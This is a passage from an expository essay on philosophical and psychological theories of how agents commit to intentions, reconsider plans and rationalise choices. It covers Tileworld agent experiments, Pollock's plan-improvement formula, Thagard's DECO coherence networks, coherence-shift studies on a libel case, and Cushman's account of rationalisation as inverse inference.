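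| B | 20 | 10 | 5 and 10 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| C | 14 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 14/7 = 2 |

If v is 5, hole B triggers the override because it is worth 8 points more than A. The agent wastes time deliberating about B, which turns out to be too far away. Hole C is worth only 2 points more than A, so the agent ignores it, although its likely value is twice as high. Changing v doesn't help, because any v that lets C through also lets B through.

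Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a variant of Tileworld to study how often an agent should reconsider. One agent reconsidered at every tick, another after a fixed number of ticks, and a third only after finishing what it was doing. The most committed agent did best when the world changed slowly, and the least committed did best when the world changed very fast.

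Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and a step and a deliberation each take one tick. An agent that deliberates before every step arrives after 20 ticks. One that deliberates only at the start arrives after 11, saving nine ticks if nothing changes on the way. But if the hole disappears after this second agent has taken three steps, it may walk the remaining seven for nothing.

These experiments tested what works for an artificial agent, so they are only indirect evidence about people. They suggest that commitment is useful when deliberation takes a lot of time or computation and plans stay relevant for long enough. Pollack and Ringuette remarked that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is very simple, as when an agent only has to evaluate a short formula.

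### A cheap test for reconsidering

The 1988 design didn't specify what should trigger the override. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani proposes an answer in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024). He imagines that you have planned a trip to New York to see a musical, bought train tickets and booked a hotel. One of your favourite artists then announces a concert near Washington. You might want to reconsider your trip, but you need some way to recognise that this event merits reconsideration when thousands of others that weekend don't.

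Comparing scores works only in worlds like Tileworld, and not always there. If an agent has 99 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible, a one-point hole next to it is better than a ten-point hole across the grid. The agent could instead compare the overall desirability of the two options, but that requires deliberation, so the override would take about as much work as the deliberation it is meant to avoid.

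Cariani's solution is to compare options on one dimension at a time, using only dimensions that the agent can check for nothing or almost nothing. He calls these known determinants of desirability. An incompatible option triggers the override if, for at least one such dimension *i*,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current option) > τᵢ

where dᵢ measures how good an option is on that dimension and τᵢ is a threshold for that dimension alone. Suppose the thresholds for the holes above are 10 points for score and 2 steps for closeness. Hole B is only 8 points better than A and is further away, so the agent ignores it. Hole C is 3 steps closer, so the agent considers it and switches. An agent that could see a hole's score only from nearby would ignore the scores of distant holes, because it couldn't check them cheaply.

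The new option must also answer the same question as the intention it would replace. The concert and the musical both answer the question of what you will do that weekend. If you haven't yet decided where to eat in New York, you don't need the override for a good restaurant, because you will consider it when you plan your meals.

This rule can still miss an option that is moderately better in several ways. Suppose a fourth hole is worth 21 points and is 2 steps away, with both its tiles one step from it. It is 9 points better than A and 2 steps closer, so it exceeds neither threshold. Yet its likely value is 21/6 = 3.5, the highest of the four. The designer could lower the thresholds, but the agent would then deliberate more often. Cariani accepts that an override that takes little computation won't always match what deliberation would conclude, and he wants researchers to compare his rule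 with its rivals in simulations.

He also suggests that an agent need not use these dimensions when it deliberates. It could build a rough model of its preferences after the fact and use it only to decide when to reconsider. An explanation that played no part in the agent's earlier choices could then affect later ones by determining which options the agent reconsiders.

### Improving one large plan

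Pollock also thinks that new plans must take account of old ones, but he doesn't exclude an option merely because it conflicts with an existing plan. His agent considers changes to the master plan that combines its local plans. A change can add several local plans and delete several others. Pollock defines its marginal expected value as

MEV(C, M) = EV(M Δ C) − EV(M)

where M is the current master plan, C is the change and M Δ C is the master plan after the change. The agent should make the change if this number is positive.

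Suppose Ana has planned to take the train and stay in a hotel, and this plan scores +4. A colleague then offers her a free lift there and back. The lift is as good as the train for friendship and rest, and it saves her the fare, so the new plan scores +5. Replacing the train with the lift therefore has a marginal value of +1, and she should accept. In the 1988 design, Ana would weigh the lift against the train only if the lift triggered the override.

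The value of a plan depends on the rest of the master plan. Recharging a robot's battery is normally useful, but not if the robot is about to replace the battery. A new plan can also ruin an old one, and this would not show up in the new plan's own expected value. Pollock's formula covers both cases because it compares the whole master plan before and after adding the new plan.

Pollock rejects the aim of finding the best possible master plan because the agent can probably improve a master plan by adding something, just as it can a local plan. Even if a best plan existed, an agent in a complicated world could always reason further about what might happen, so it would never know it had found that plan. It therefore has to act on the best plan it has found so far.

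A satisficer, in Simon's sense, settles for the first plan that is good enough. Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is even slightly better than doing nothing, but replaces it if it finds a better one. For example, a robot truck that has planned to refuel at one station should switch if it discovers a cheaper one.

Pollock thinks agents must make such improvements locally, because otherwise an agent would have to replan its entire life to make a sandwich. His method assumes that rough local plans are usually worth having, and that the value of two plans together is usually the sum of their separate values. It also assumes that when plans interfere, the agent can discover this with a manageable amount of reasoning and can often repair the plans without starting again.

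An agent can use the formula to evaluate a change once it has thought of one, but it also needs a way to choose which changes to consider. Pollock suggests working backwards from goals to the steps that would achieve them. This would let the diamond-seeking agent, which needed both a map and a shovel, add both at once. An agent could also use Bratman's filter to limit the changes it considers, and Pollock's formula to evaluate those that remain.

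### The objection that values do all the work

The philosopher Chandra Sripada doubts that intentions explain much, and argues in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025) that people act on representations of value, which they consult at each decision. On this view, Ana keeps returning to the visit because it still seems worthwhile each time she thinks of it. Her behaviour is stable because her values and circumstances are. Byrnes's theory of valence explains persistence in much the same way.

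*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a case that is difficult for this view. Someone has to do an unpleasant job before Friday. Each day from Monday, she can do it or put it off, but the risk that something will get in the way grows as Friday approaches. The abstract cites psychological studies in which people manage to plan such a job for early in the week and then do it.

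Suppose getting the job done is worth 100 to her. Putting it off from Monday to Tuesday carries a 1% risk that she will never do it, from Tuesday to Wednesday 2%, from Wednesday to Thursday 4%, and from Thursday to Friday 8%. Each day, the relief of not having to do it that day is worth 5. On Sunday she expects the job to be equally unpleasant whenever she does it, so she prefers Monday, when the risk is lowest. But on Monday, putting it off brings relief worth 5 and lowers the job's expected value by only 1. If she looks just one day ahead, she will put the job off again on Tuesday and Wednesday, and do it on Thursday.

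A defender of the value-based view could reply that the agent can look further ahead. On Tuesday she might realise that she will also put the job off on Wednesday. Waiting carries a total risk of about 6%, which outweighs the relief, so she does the job on Tuesday. She acts earlier without relying on a standing intention, but she had wanted to do the job on Monday.

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* considers this kind of explanation, in which the agent calculates the growing risk and adopts a policy of acting early. It also considers the idea that mentally rehearsing the early action could help her treat a sequence of steps as a unit. It finds both unsatisfactory because they use memory only to supply information, while the agent also needs to remember a commitment that protects her from temptation. Saying that her doing the job early proves it wasn't a burden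 to her is no more informative than saying that someone who goes to the dentist must have had a positive thought about going.

### A filter that works before valuation

In *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), Frederik Junker, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, wants to combine the two views. Junker accepts that value affects what people do but argues that a standing intention also removes options before the agent has computed their value. A gate that responded only to value couldn't do this, because the agent would value some of the excluded options highly. Ana would like the free lift if she thought about it, so if she has settled on the train and never considers the lift, low value can't explain why.

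Sripada could answer that people learn to dislike reopening settled questions. The thought of changing the plan would then have a low value, and Ana would drop it before asking how good the lift is. But something in her would first have to detect that the lift conflicts with her plan, so the value-based account would contain a consistency check like the one in Bratman's design. Conversely, an account that gives intentions a role can still give value a large one. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on the *Brains* blog, describes intentions as the result of a calculation of expected value that takes desires as inputs.

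An experiment that measured Ana's attention or brain activity could help separate the possibilities. If her intention removes the lift before she values it, her response should vary little with how good the offer is. If she values every option and then rejects the ones that conflict with her plan, a much better offer should produce a stronger response, even when she turns it down.

Junker also argues that intentions change while the person holding them isn't thinking about them. He describes someone who has chosen a career and never reconsiders it, yet finds months later that it no longer motivates her. Her brain may have replayed past experiences and lowered the value it attaches to the career. Her memory of the plan may also have become more abstract, so that she no longer intends to take a particular job but to have a certain kind of career. The new intention allows a similar job in another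 city, which the old one excluded. This changes the filter even though she has neither deliberated nor come to value that job more. Junker suggests that she starts to deliberate only when such changes are large enough to make it worth the effort.

### Whether ends come before means

Even if intentions do filter options, people may not form them in the order Bratman describes, first settling on an end and then looking for means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), another conference abstract, argues that people choose ends and means together. It defines planning as using a model of the world to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. On this definition, planning is a form of deliberation, so it must begin before the agent forms an intention and stops deliberating.

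The abstract's evidence comes from tasks in which an early choice affects which options a person gets later. Suppose the left door leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B otherwise, while the right door leads to room A only 30% of the time. If the reward is 10 in room A and 2 in room B, the left door has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the right door 4.4. If the rewards are swapped, the right door is better. In experiments like this, people's first choices change with the later rewards and the chances of reaching them.

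So people can take later steps into account when they make an earlier choice, but they may also make commitments. A person can learn a task with two doors and two rooms by repeating it, whereas Ana has to decide about Saturday before she knows which hotels have space. Bratman's theory allows her to choose the visit first for this reason. If every hotel is too expensive, she might look for another place to sleep. But she might also come to feel that her friend would be just as happy with a call, which fits the theory less well.

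## The view that actions and goals settle together into a coherent plan

If Ana settles for a call because the hotels are too expensive, and comes to feel that a call was all she wanted, she has changed her goal to suit the means she has left. The philosophers Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram think this is a normal part of deciding. According to their theory of deliberative coherence, people choose actions and goals together by selecting the plan whose parts fit together best. They call this inference to the best plan, by analogy with a scientist who infers the theory that best explains the evidence.

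People also adopt new goals because of what they already do. In Thagard and Millgram's examples, someone who likes to run every day adopts the goal of running a marathon, and an academic torn between teaching and research decides to write a book based on one of her courses, which helps with both.

### Six principles

Thagard (2001), in *How to Make Decisions*, sets out the theory as six principles. In plain words, they are:

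1. Fit works in both directions. If an action fits a goal, the goal fits the action equally well.
2. Actions that together help to achieve a goal fit that goal and each other. The more actions the goal requires, the weaker the fit, which favours simple plans.
3. Two actions or goals conflict strongly if a person can't have both, and weakly if having both is difficult.
4. Some goals are desirable for their own sake. These are intrinsic goals.
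5. How well things fit can depend on factual beliefs, such as whether working at a more famous university makes people happier.
6. People decide by judging how well a whole set of actions and goals fits together.

### Howard's job offer

Thagard and Millgram turned these principles into a program called DECO. It represents each action and goal by a unit with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Units that fit together have an excitatory link, so each raises the other's activation. Units that conflict have an inhibitory link, so each lowers the other's. A special unit, whose activation is always 1, has an excitatory link to every intrinsic goal. All other units start at 0, and the program repeatedly updates them together until their activations are stable.

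DECO takes its updating method from ECHO, a program for choosing between scientific theories. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives the rule. A unit first adds up its input from the units linked to it:

n = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ to aₖ are the activations of those units and w₁ to wₖ are the weights of the links, which are negative for inhibitory links. The unit's own activation, a, then changes as follows:

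- If n is positive, the new activation is 0.95a + n(1 − a).
- Otherwise, the new activation is 0.95a + n(a + 1).

Each round, a unit loses 5% of its activation and then moves up or down according to its input. For example, a unit at 0.5 with an input of 0.1 moves to 0.475 + 0.05 = 0.525. The brackets make the steps smaller as the unit approaches 1 or −1.

Thagard and Millgram's main example is Howard, a decision theorist who can't decide whether to accept a job at Harvard. When a philosopher suggests that he calculate his expected utility, Howard replies with annoyance that this is a serious decision. His intrinsic goals are scientific progress, his own happiness and his family's happiness. His two possible actions affect these goals through six subgoals.

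| Subgoal | Action that supports it | Intrinsic goals linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Moving | Science, own happiness |
| Excitement | Moving | Science, own happiness |
| Salary | Moving | Own happiness |
| Intellectual environment | Moving | Science |
| Own comfort | Staying | Own happiness |
| Family's comfort | Staying | Family's happiness |

Howard's happiness and his family's happiness also support each other. Moving and staying inhibit each other, and excitement and Howard's own comfort do so at half the strength.

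When Thagard and Millgram ran DECO, moving won and staying ended with negative activation. Activation spreads from the special unit to the intrinsic goals in the first round, the subgoals in the second and the actions in the third. Six routes lead from the intrinsic goals to moving and two lead to staying, so after three rounds moving has three times as much activation. Moving then inhibits staying, which leaves the comfort goals with less support.

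If Howard also values comfort for its own sake, the special unit sends activation directly to both comfort goals. Activation now reaches staying in the second round, before it reaches moving. Thagard and Millgram report that staying wins in this version.

### How much depends on the weights

The programmer chooses the weights of the links. Thagard and Millgram gave all the supporting links in Howard's network the same weight because they knew too little about him to do otherwise. They argued that the pattern of links matters more than the weights, since people rarely know exactly how much an action will help.

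We can check this by recalculating the example with different weights. For ECHO, Thagard chose 0.04 for excitatory links and −0.06 for inhibitory ones, after trying magnitudes from 0.01 to 0.1 for each. The table below gives the approximate final activations with these weights, and with inhibitory links of −0.2 between the two actions and −0.1 between excitement and comfort.

| Version | Moving | Staying |
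|---|---|---|
| Comfort not intrinsic, ECHO's weights | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Comfort intrinsic, ECHO's weights | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Comfort intrinsic, stronger inhibition | −0.8 | 0.8 |

If comfort is an intrinsic goal, staying leads at first under ECHO's weights, but moving overtakes it. With stronger inhibition, staying suppresses moving before moving can overtake it. Howard's goals and the pattern of links are the same in both versions, so the choice of weights matters more than Thagard and Millgram suggest.

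Staying is also not the most coherent plan in the last row. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines a plan's coherence as the total strength of the links it satisfies. A plan accepts some elements and rejects the rest. It satisfies a supporting link if it accepts both ends or rejects both, and a conflicting link if it accepts exactly one. If Howard moves and gives up his own comfort, he breaks three supporting links: the two that make his comfort desirable, and the one between staying and his family's comfort. If he stays, he breaks at least four. The network settles on staying because staying was ahead early on.

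As in the textbook picture, there are usually too many plans to check. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A network like DECO only approximates the best plan.

Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in *Coherence*, explain that an approximate division may be almost as coherent as the best one yet accept completely different things. In Howard's case, two divisions that differ by only one broken link lead to different careers. They also point out that swapping everything accepted with everything rejected satisfies the same links, so coherence alone isn't enough to choose between a set of beliefs and its exact opposite. The same is true of plans, so DECO needs intrinsic goals to break the tie.

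### Adjusting everything at once

In Byrnes's cycle, Ana drops the idea of a hotel as soon as its valence is negative. In DECO, a unit with low activation stays in the network and can recover if a unit that supports it becomes more active. The order in which ideas arise makes no difference, because the network contains every unit from the start.

DECO can also reject goals, whereas the fragment account usually treats goals as fixed while they filter the options. In the last row of the table, the network rejects excitement, prestige, salary and intellectual environment along with the move. It even rejects scientific progress, although that is one of Howard's intrinsic goals. Thagard accepts that other goals can at least partly deactivate a basic one. He describes students who want a weekend of fun, then realise that an important exam or next term's tuition fees matter more to them.

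But someone has to give DECO its list of actions and goals. The program doesn't explain how Howard thought of an option or, as Thagard acknowledges, where new goals come from. The two accounts could therefore describe different parts of the same process, in which fragments come to mind one at a time and the network settles again after each one. The order of ideas would then matter after all, because an early idea could gain enough activation to suppress a later one.

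Thagard later added emotion in a program called HOTCO, which gives each unit a second number for its emotional appeal. This number also spreads along the links and can conflict with the first. On the first warm day after winter, a student may judge that finishing her overdue work best fits her goals, but go outside anyway. Byrnes would explain her choice with a single signal, valence, which was higher for the thought of going outside.

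### Ratings that move before the verdict

If fit works in both directions, someone who begins to favour an option should also begin to think better of the considerations that support it. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon (1999) looked for such shifts using an invented libel case. A software company, Quest, sues Smith, an investor who posted a critical message about it shortly before it went bankrupt. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether the message caused the bankruptcy, whether Smith acted out of spite, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which isn't.

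In the first experiment, 54 students rated general claims related to these points before they knew about the case. They later read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. The scale ran from −5 to 5, with positive numbers favouring Quest. Students who went on to decide for Quest started with an average of 0.37 and finished at 1.42. Those who decided for Smith started at −0.20 and finished at −1.56. (These figures leave out six students who changed sides along the way.)

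Some of the students also rated the points before giving a verdict, while they believed they were waiting for another judge's ruling. Their ratings had already changed about as much as they would by the end.

This could also have happened without the emerging verdict affecting the ratings, if the students judged each point separately, formed different impressions, and then decided for whichever side had impressed them more. But in that case, a student's view on one point would not help much in predicting her view on an unrelated one. After the verdict, 20 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were reliably positive, compared with only 2 before the students read the case.

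In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon tried to cause a shift by telling 32 students that Smith had a history of honest criticism and another 32 that he had a history of harming companies. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. Ratings on points other than Smith's motive also moved. Some of this is reasonable, because an unscrupulous man is more likely to have posted a false message. It would be more surprising if Smith's character affected whether the internet seemed like a newspaper. The ratings did differ in that direction, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Holyoak and Simon's case for such remote effects depends more on a statistical model of all the ratings.

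The students may have privately reached a verdict by the time of the middle ratings. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, therefore told 125 students to memorise the case and didn't mention a verdict until later. The gap in ratings between students who later sided with Quest and those who later sided with Smith still grew from 0.77 to 2.18 before anyone asked for a decision, and reached 2.67 afterwards. In a further experiment with 166 students, the shift was about the same size whether they expected to decide the case, hear more about it or explain it to someone else. Students who rated the general claims twice without reading the case showed no shift.

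These results count against the psychologist Leon Festinger's view that people re-evaluate their options only after committing to one. They also fit poorly with explanations based on wishes, like the one Byrnes gives for motivated reasoning, because the students had nothing to gain from either verdict. But the shifts also occurred in the memory task, so it is unclear how much they contribute to a decision. People may simply make confusing material more coherent in order to understand it, and then choose the side that now seems stronger.

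The results also complicate the claim that people find their reasons after choosing. Suppose a student says she decided for Quest because Smith's message caused the bankruptcy. She may have believed this before she gave her verdict, but more strongly because she was already leaning towards Quest. Part of what looks like after-the-fact justification can therefore happen while a person is still deciding.

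### Weaker shifts in everyday choices

*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) reports a study of a choice between two jobs, which is less ambiguous than a libel case. One job, at a chain called Splendor, had a shorter commute and a private office. The other, at Bonnie's Best, had a higher salary and more holiday. In the first experiment, 80 students rated how desirable and how important these features were, both before learning about the offers and after choosing. The experimenters put one job in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Most students chose the job in the better location, and they also came to rate its other features more favourably, even though a better location doesn't improve a feature such as a private office.

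In the second experiment, the jobs did not differ in location, and the experimenters told another 80 students to wait because a third company might buy one of the employers. They multiplied desirability by importance to get an index on which negative numbers favoured Bonnie's Best.

| Eventual choice | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
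| Splendor | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Students who chose Bonnie's Best made most of their shift while waiting, but those who chose Splendor showed no reliable shift until they had chosen. Simon and colleagues suggest that the shifts were smaller than in the legal case partly because people cannot persuade themselves to prefer a lower salary.

In *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, people chose between snacks that differed in pleasure and nutrition. Over five experiments, their ratings of both qualities moved in favour of the snack they chose, and the shifts were larger when the choice was harder. This is consistent with the idea that the shifts help people separate options that start out close together. But the experiments compared ratings before and after the choice, so they can't establish when the ratings moved.

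### Whether the theory predicts or only fits

Holyoak and Simon also simulated their legal experiment with Co3, a variant of ECHO. They set the weights by hand for one imaginary student, whose opinions were all weak but who disliked internet regulation slightly more than anything else. This small difference was enough for the network to reach a firm verdict for Smith and accept all of his arguments. The program includes some randomness, and other runs produced the opposite verdict, with the student's opinions reversed to match. Holyoak and Simon intended only to show that such a network can produce coherence shifts, and the simulation does show this. They did not try to match the size of the real students' shifts, and a model that can end in either verdict is hard to refute with any one student's decision.

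The theory predicts that when people change their minds, their ratings should change too. Six students switched sides in Holyoak and Simon's first experiment, and the three who moved to Smith didn't end up with ratings that favoured him. A later set of studies, *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, found that people's evaluations of the facts did shift to match when their preferred verdict changed. The pattern of shifts also stayed the same when the experimenters altered the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, although these changes affected how many people chose each verdict.

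Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, used simulations to predict the direction of the shifts. They studied judgements that people make from several cues of differing reliability. People who apply a simple rule, such as following the best cue, have no reason to change how much they trust that cue while using it. A coherence network predicts that people's trust in the cues will change, and it did in three experiments.

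Andreas Glöckner has since compared a network model of this kind with its main rivals over about a decade of experiments. A typical question asks whether San Antonio or Sacramento is the bigger city, which people might answer by considering the size of each state and how often they hear the city mentioned. According to a report of one of his talks by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the model predicted over 90% of individual choices and fitted the data better than its rivals. It also predicts that people choose faster and more confidently when the evidence is more coherent. These tests are much stricter than Howard's example, in which the model only had to match a result that Thagard and Millgram found plausible.

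But the experimenters in these studies supplied the options and cues and didn't ask anyone to construct a plan, so the evidence is about how people settle a choice once they have those elements. Simon, Pham and colleagues also limited their conclusions to complex and ambiguous decisions, and didn't expect them to hold when the considerations clearly favour one side.

### Remembering the earlier ratings

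In their last experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall, as accurately as they could, the first ratings they had given about half an hour earlier. With Smith's motive excluded, students who had decided for Quest had started with an average of −0.10 but remembered 0.16. Those who had decided for Smith had started at −0.34 but remembered −0.81. The students' current opinions were a better predictor of the ratings they remembered than their original ratings were. A student who tries to explain her verdict by recalling what she thought at the start may therefore sincerely describe an opinion she formed while deciding.

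## The view that reasons are mostly found after the choice

The student who misremembers her first opinion of the libel case at least weighed the evidence before giving a verdict. But several psychologists think that something other than reasoning usually settles what a person does or thinks, and that the person reasons afterwards to explain or defend it. They disagree about why people reason after the fact.

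### Reasoning as explanation and defence

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga developed his theory while studying patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. He proposes that many systems in the brain can start an action, and that a separate system, usually in the left hemisphere, produces a running explanation of what the person does. This system, which he calls the interpreter, makes sense of events so that the person has one coherent account of herself and her surroundings. Its explanation may be correct if it has information about the real cause of an action, but otherwise it produces a plausible explanation from whatever information it has. The result is a confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one did something, which the person usually can't tell from a true one.

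In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes a similar claim about moral judgement. Drawing on the philosopher David Hume and the psychologist Robert Zajonc, he argues that feeling comes first, whereas most researchers had assumed that people reason their way to moral verdicts. Someone hears about an act and it immediately seems wrong to her. If anyone asks why, she looks for arguments as a lawyer does for a client. Haidt thinks moral reasoning is mainly for influencing other people.

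Haidt thinks that reasoning can sometimes change a judgement. His social intuitionist model has six links, which we can illustrate with two friends, Ben and Carla, who disagree about reading a dead relative's diary.

1. Intuitive judgement: Ben imagines reading the diary, and it seems wrong.
2. Post-hoc reasoning: he looks for arguments to support this verdict.
3. Reasoned persuasion: he gives Carla his arguments, which may change her mind by giving her a new intuition.
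4. Social persuasion: Carla may also change her mind just because a friend disapproves.
5. Reasoned judgement: Ben follows an argument to a conclusion that goes against his intuition, and accepts it.
6. Private reflection: Ben imagines the case from the point of view of a grandchild who never met the writer, and has a new intuition that competes with the old one.

Haidt thinks the first four links account for most judgements. Reasoned judgement is rare, and happens mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has the time and ability to think. So when Haidt calls reasoning post hoc, he mostly means the reasoning people do alone. In conversation, one person's after-the-fact defence can change another person's mind.

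In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine argues that private reasoning matters more than this view implies. People can sometimes interrupt an automatic reaction, and the reaction may itself come from earlier reasoning. Someone who became a vegetarian after months of thought may eventually feel disgusted by meat before she has time to think. A psychologist who measured only her disgust would conclude that her reasons came afterwards, even though she had worked them out years earlier.

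The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber extend the social explanation to all reasoning. According to their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason in order to persuade each other and judge each other's arguments. Someone who collects arguments only for her own side is a poor investigator but a good advocate, and her listeners can look for the flaws she missed. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be less critical of their own arguments than of other people's. As Cushman notes, most reasoning is a kind of rationalisation on this theory.

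The psychologist Wim De Neys describes some evidence that fits this theory. People who immediately give the right answer to a tricky arithmetic puzzle often can't explain it until they have thought for longer. Since their answer was already right, they seem to deliberate to find an argument they could show to someone else. But they also come to understand something they had only sensed, and Cushman cites the finding to support his own theory that rationalising helps the person who does it.

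### What people can learn from their own actions

People often come to believe the explanations they give for their actions, and Cushman asks what good this does them. Suppose you want a biscuit, believe the biscuits are in the kitchen, and walk into the living room. Deciding that the biscuits are in the living room would make your beliefs fit your action, but it would add a second mistake to the first. If people acted only from sound reasoning or by mistake, they would gain nothing by changing their beliefs to match what they did.

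Cushman answers that people also act from instinct, social norms and habit. None of these requires a person to work out the consequences of what she does, but all of them tend to produce useful behaviour. Natural selection shapes instincts, cultures tend to keep norms that benefit the people who follow them, and rewards strengthen habits. An action can therefore reflect facts that the person doesn't know. An infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without any belief about falling. If she then concludes that heights are dangerous, she has learned something true, even though that belief didn't cause her to pull back.

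His example of a norm is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic. A woman who obeyed the taboo only because everyone else did might conclude that the seafood was dangerous, and then work out that she shouldn't give it to her baby or anyone who was ill. The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer object that most of the mothers researchers interviewed already believed the food was risky. The interviews don't show whether the mothers obeyed because they believed this or came to believe it because they obeyed, so the example illustrates how rationalising could help but doesn't establish that it did.

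Habits are a harder case, because people learn habits and beliefs from the same experiences. Someone who habitually turns on the light when she enters a room presumably knows what the switch does. Cushman replies that people can forget the facts but keep the habit, or form the habit without noticing the facts. A habit can also contain information about which subgoals are worth pursuing. A tennis player who has won many points by running to the net after her serve may come to do it automatically. If she then explains that she wanted to attack while her opponent was off balance, she gains a subgoal that she can use when planning other points.

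Planning uses beliefs and desires, so it helps to have information in that form. An instinct to recoil from snakes is useful when a snake is nearby, but a belief that snakes are dangerous can also help someone choose where to camp. Cushman uses the term "representational exchange" for converting information from one form to another, and thinks it happens in other directions besides instinct to belief. A downhill skier may study a course on foot and then rehearse it in her hotel room, which turns slow planning into habits she can use at 80 miles an hour.

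### Working backwards from an action

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they want a machine to learn by watching people. They can use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes actions and infers which rewards would make them sensible. Cushman thinks a person who rationalises does roughly the same thing with her own actions. He writes the inference like this:

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

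Here a is the action, d is a set of desires and b is a set of beliefs. The left side is the probability of those desires and beliefs, given the action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, the first term is the probability that a rational person with those desires and beliefs would act that way, and the second is how probable the desires and beliefs were beforehand.

Suppose a hiker who knows nothing about snakes sees one and jumps back. For simplicity, we assume she already wants to avoid injury, so she only has to infer a belief. The table uses invented numbers for three possible beliefs, the last of which is Cushman's joke.

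| Belief | Probability beforehand | Chance that a rational person who believed this would jump | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes are harmless | 0.799 | 0.1 | 0.0799 | 31% |
| Snakes bite | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 69% |
| Snakes shoot crossbows | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.3% |

Each value in the final column is one of the three products divided by their sum, 0.2608. Crossbows would explain the jump just as well as biting, but the idea started out so unlikely that it remains unlikely. The hiker now thinks snakes probably bite, and can use this belief in her plans.

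The calculation treats her jump as the result of her beliefs, when in fact she jumped by instinct. She ends up with a true belief about snakes but is wrong about why she jumped, which is why Cushman calls rationalisation a "useful fiction". He claims only that simpler mental processes may give roughly the same result as the multiplication, not that people do it.

The hiker could also have explained her jump by a desire to avoid anything long and thin. She would then stay away from snakes, but also from walking sticks, so the benefit depends on her already having sensible expectations. If the snake turned out to be rubber, Cushman expects she would dismiss the jump as a mistake and learn nothing from it. He leaves open how people decide which of their actions to learn from.

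### Self-knowledge and reflective equilibrium

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as they infer other people's. A man who notices that he keeps glancing at a colleague and blushing may conclude that he is falling in love. If he is right, he has discovered something that was already true of him. The hiker, by contrast, has created a belief she didn't have when she jumped. Self-knowledge succeeds when it identifies the real cause of an action, but on Cushman's theory a rationalisation can succeed without doing so, as long as the new belief is true or the new desire is useful.

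The philosopher Adina Roskies points out that a reason invented after one choice may guide later ones. If the hiker later moves her tent because she thinks snakes are dangerous, she will be right to give that as her reason. So even if experimenters show that people invent reasons for unfamiliar choices, people may still give their real reasons for choices they have made many times.

Philosophers also use a method called reflective equilibrium to make their reactions and their reasons agree. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles, and revises either until they fit. Cushman considers this another example of representational exchange. It differs from rationalising a past action because she can revise her reaction as well as her principles, and because she does so deliberately. The hiker can't take back her jump, but someone who felt that a lie was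 harmless might decide on reflection that it wasn't.

Some philosophers doubt that a quick intuition should ever count against careful reasoning. Cushman answers that reasoning can show people how to get what they want but can't by itself improve what they want. Instincts and norms may contain information about which goals are worth having. However, he defines a better goal as one that does more for a person's biological fitness, and he leaves philosophers to say whether they care about that kind of improvement.

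### Objections and Cushman's reply

The journal published Cushman's article with 26 commentaries and his reply. In one commentary, *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) accept that rationalising is useful but doubt that it's useful mainly because it gives people true beliefs. They imagine someone who walks her dog along the road instead of the river, partly for reasons she isn't aware of, and concludes that she must be afraid of the river. The next day, her new fear adds to the original influences. She now avoids the river more strongly than her fear can explain, so she infers that she is even more afraid. Eventually the river terrifies her, although she has learned nothing new about it.

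This could happen quickly in the hiker's case. If she treats a second jump as fresh evidence, her probability that "snakes bite" rises from 69% to 95%, and a third jump raises it to 99%. A careful reasoner would realise that a single instinct caused all three jumps and count it only once. But the hiker can't do this if she thinks she had a reason for each jump.

Stanford and colleagues also describe their own study, in which people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work. The child's circumstances were the same in both cases. The participants' factual beliefs had become less accurate but more consistent with their moral views. Stanford and colleagues suggest that this consistency is the main benefit of rationalising, because it makes people easier to predict and therefore more attractive to cooperate with.

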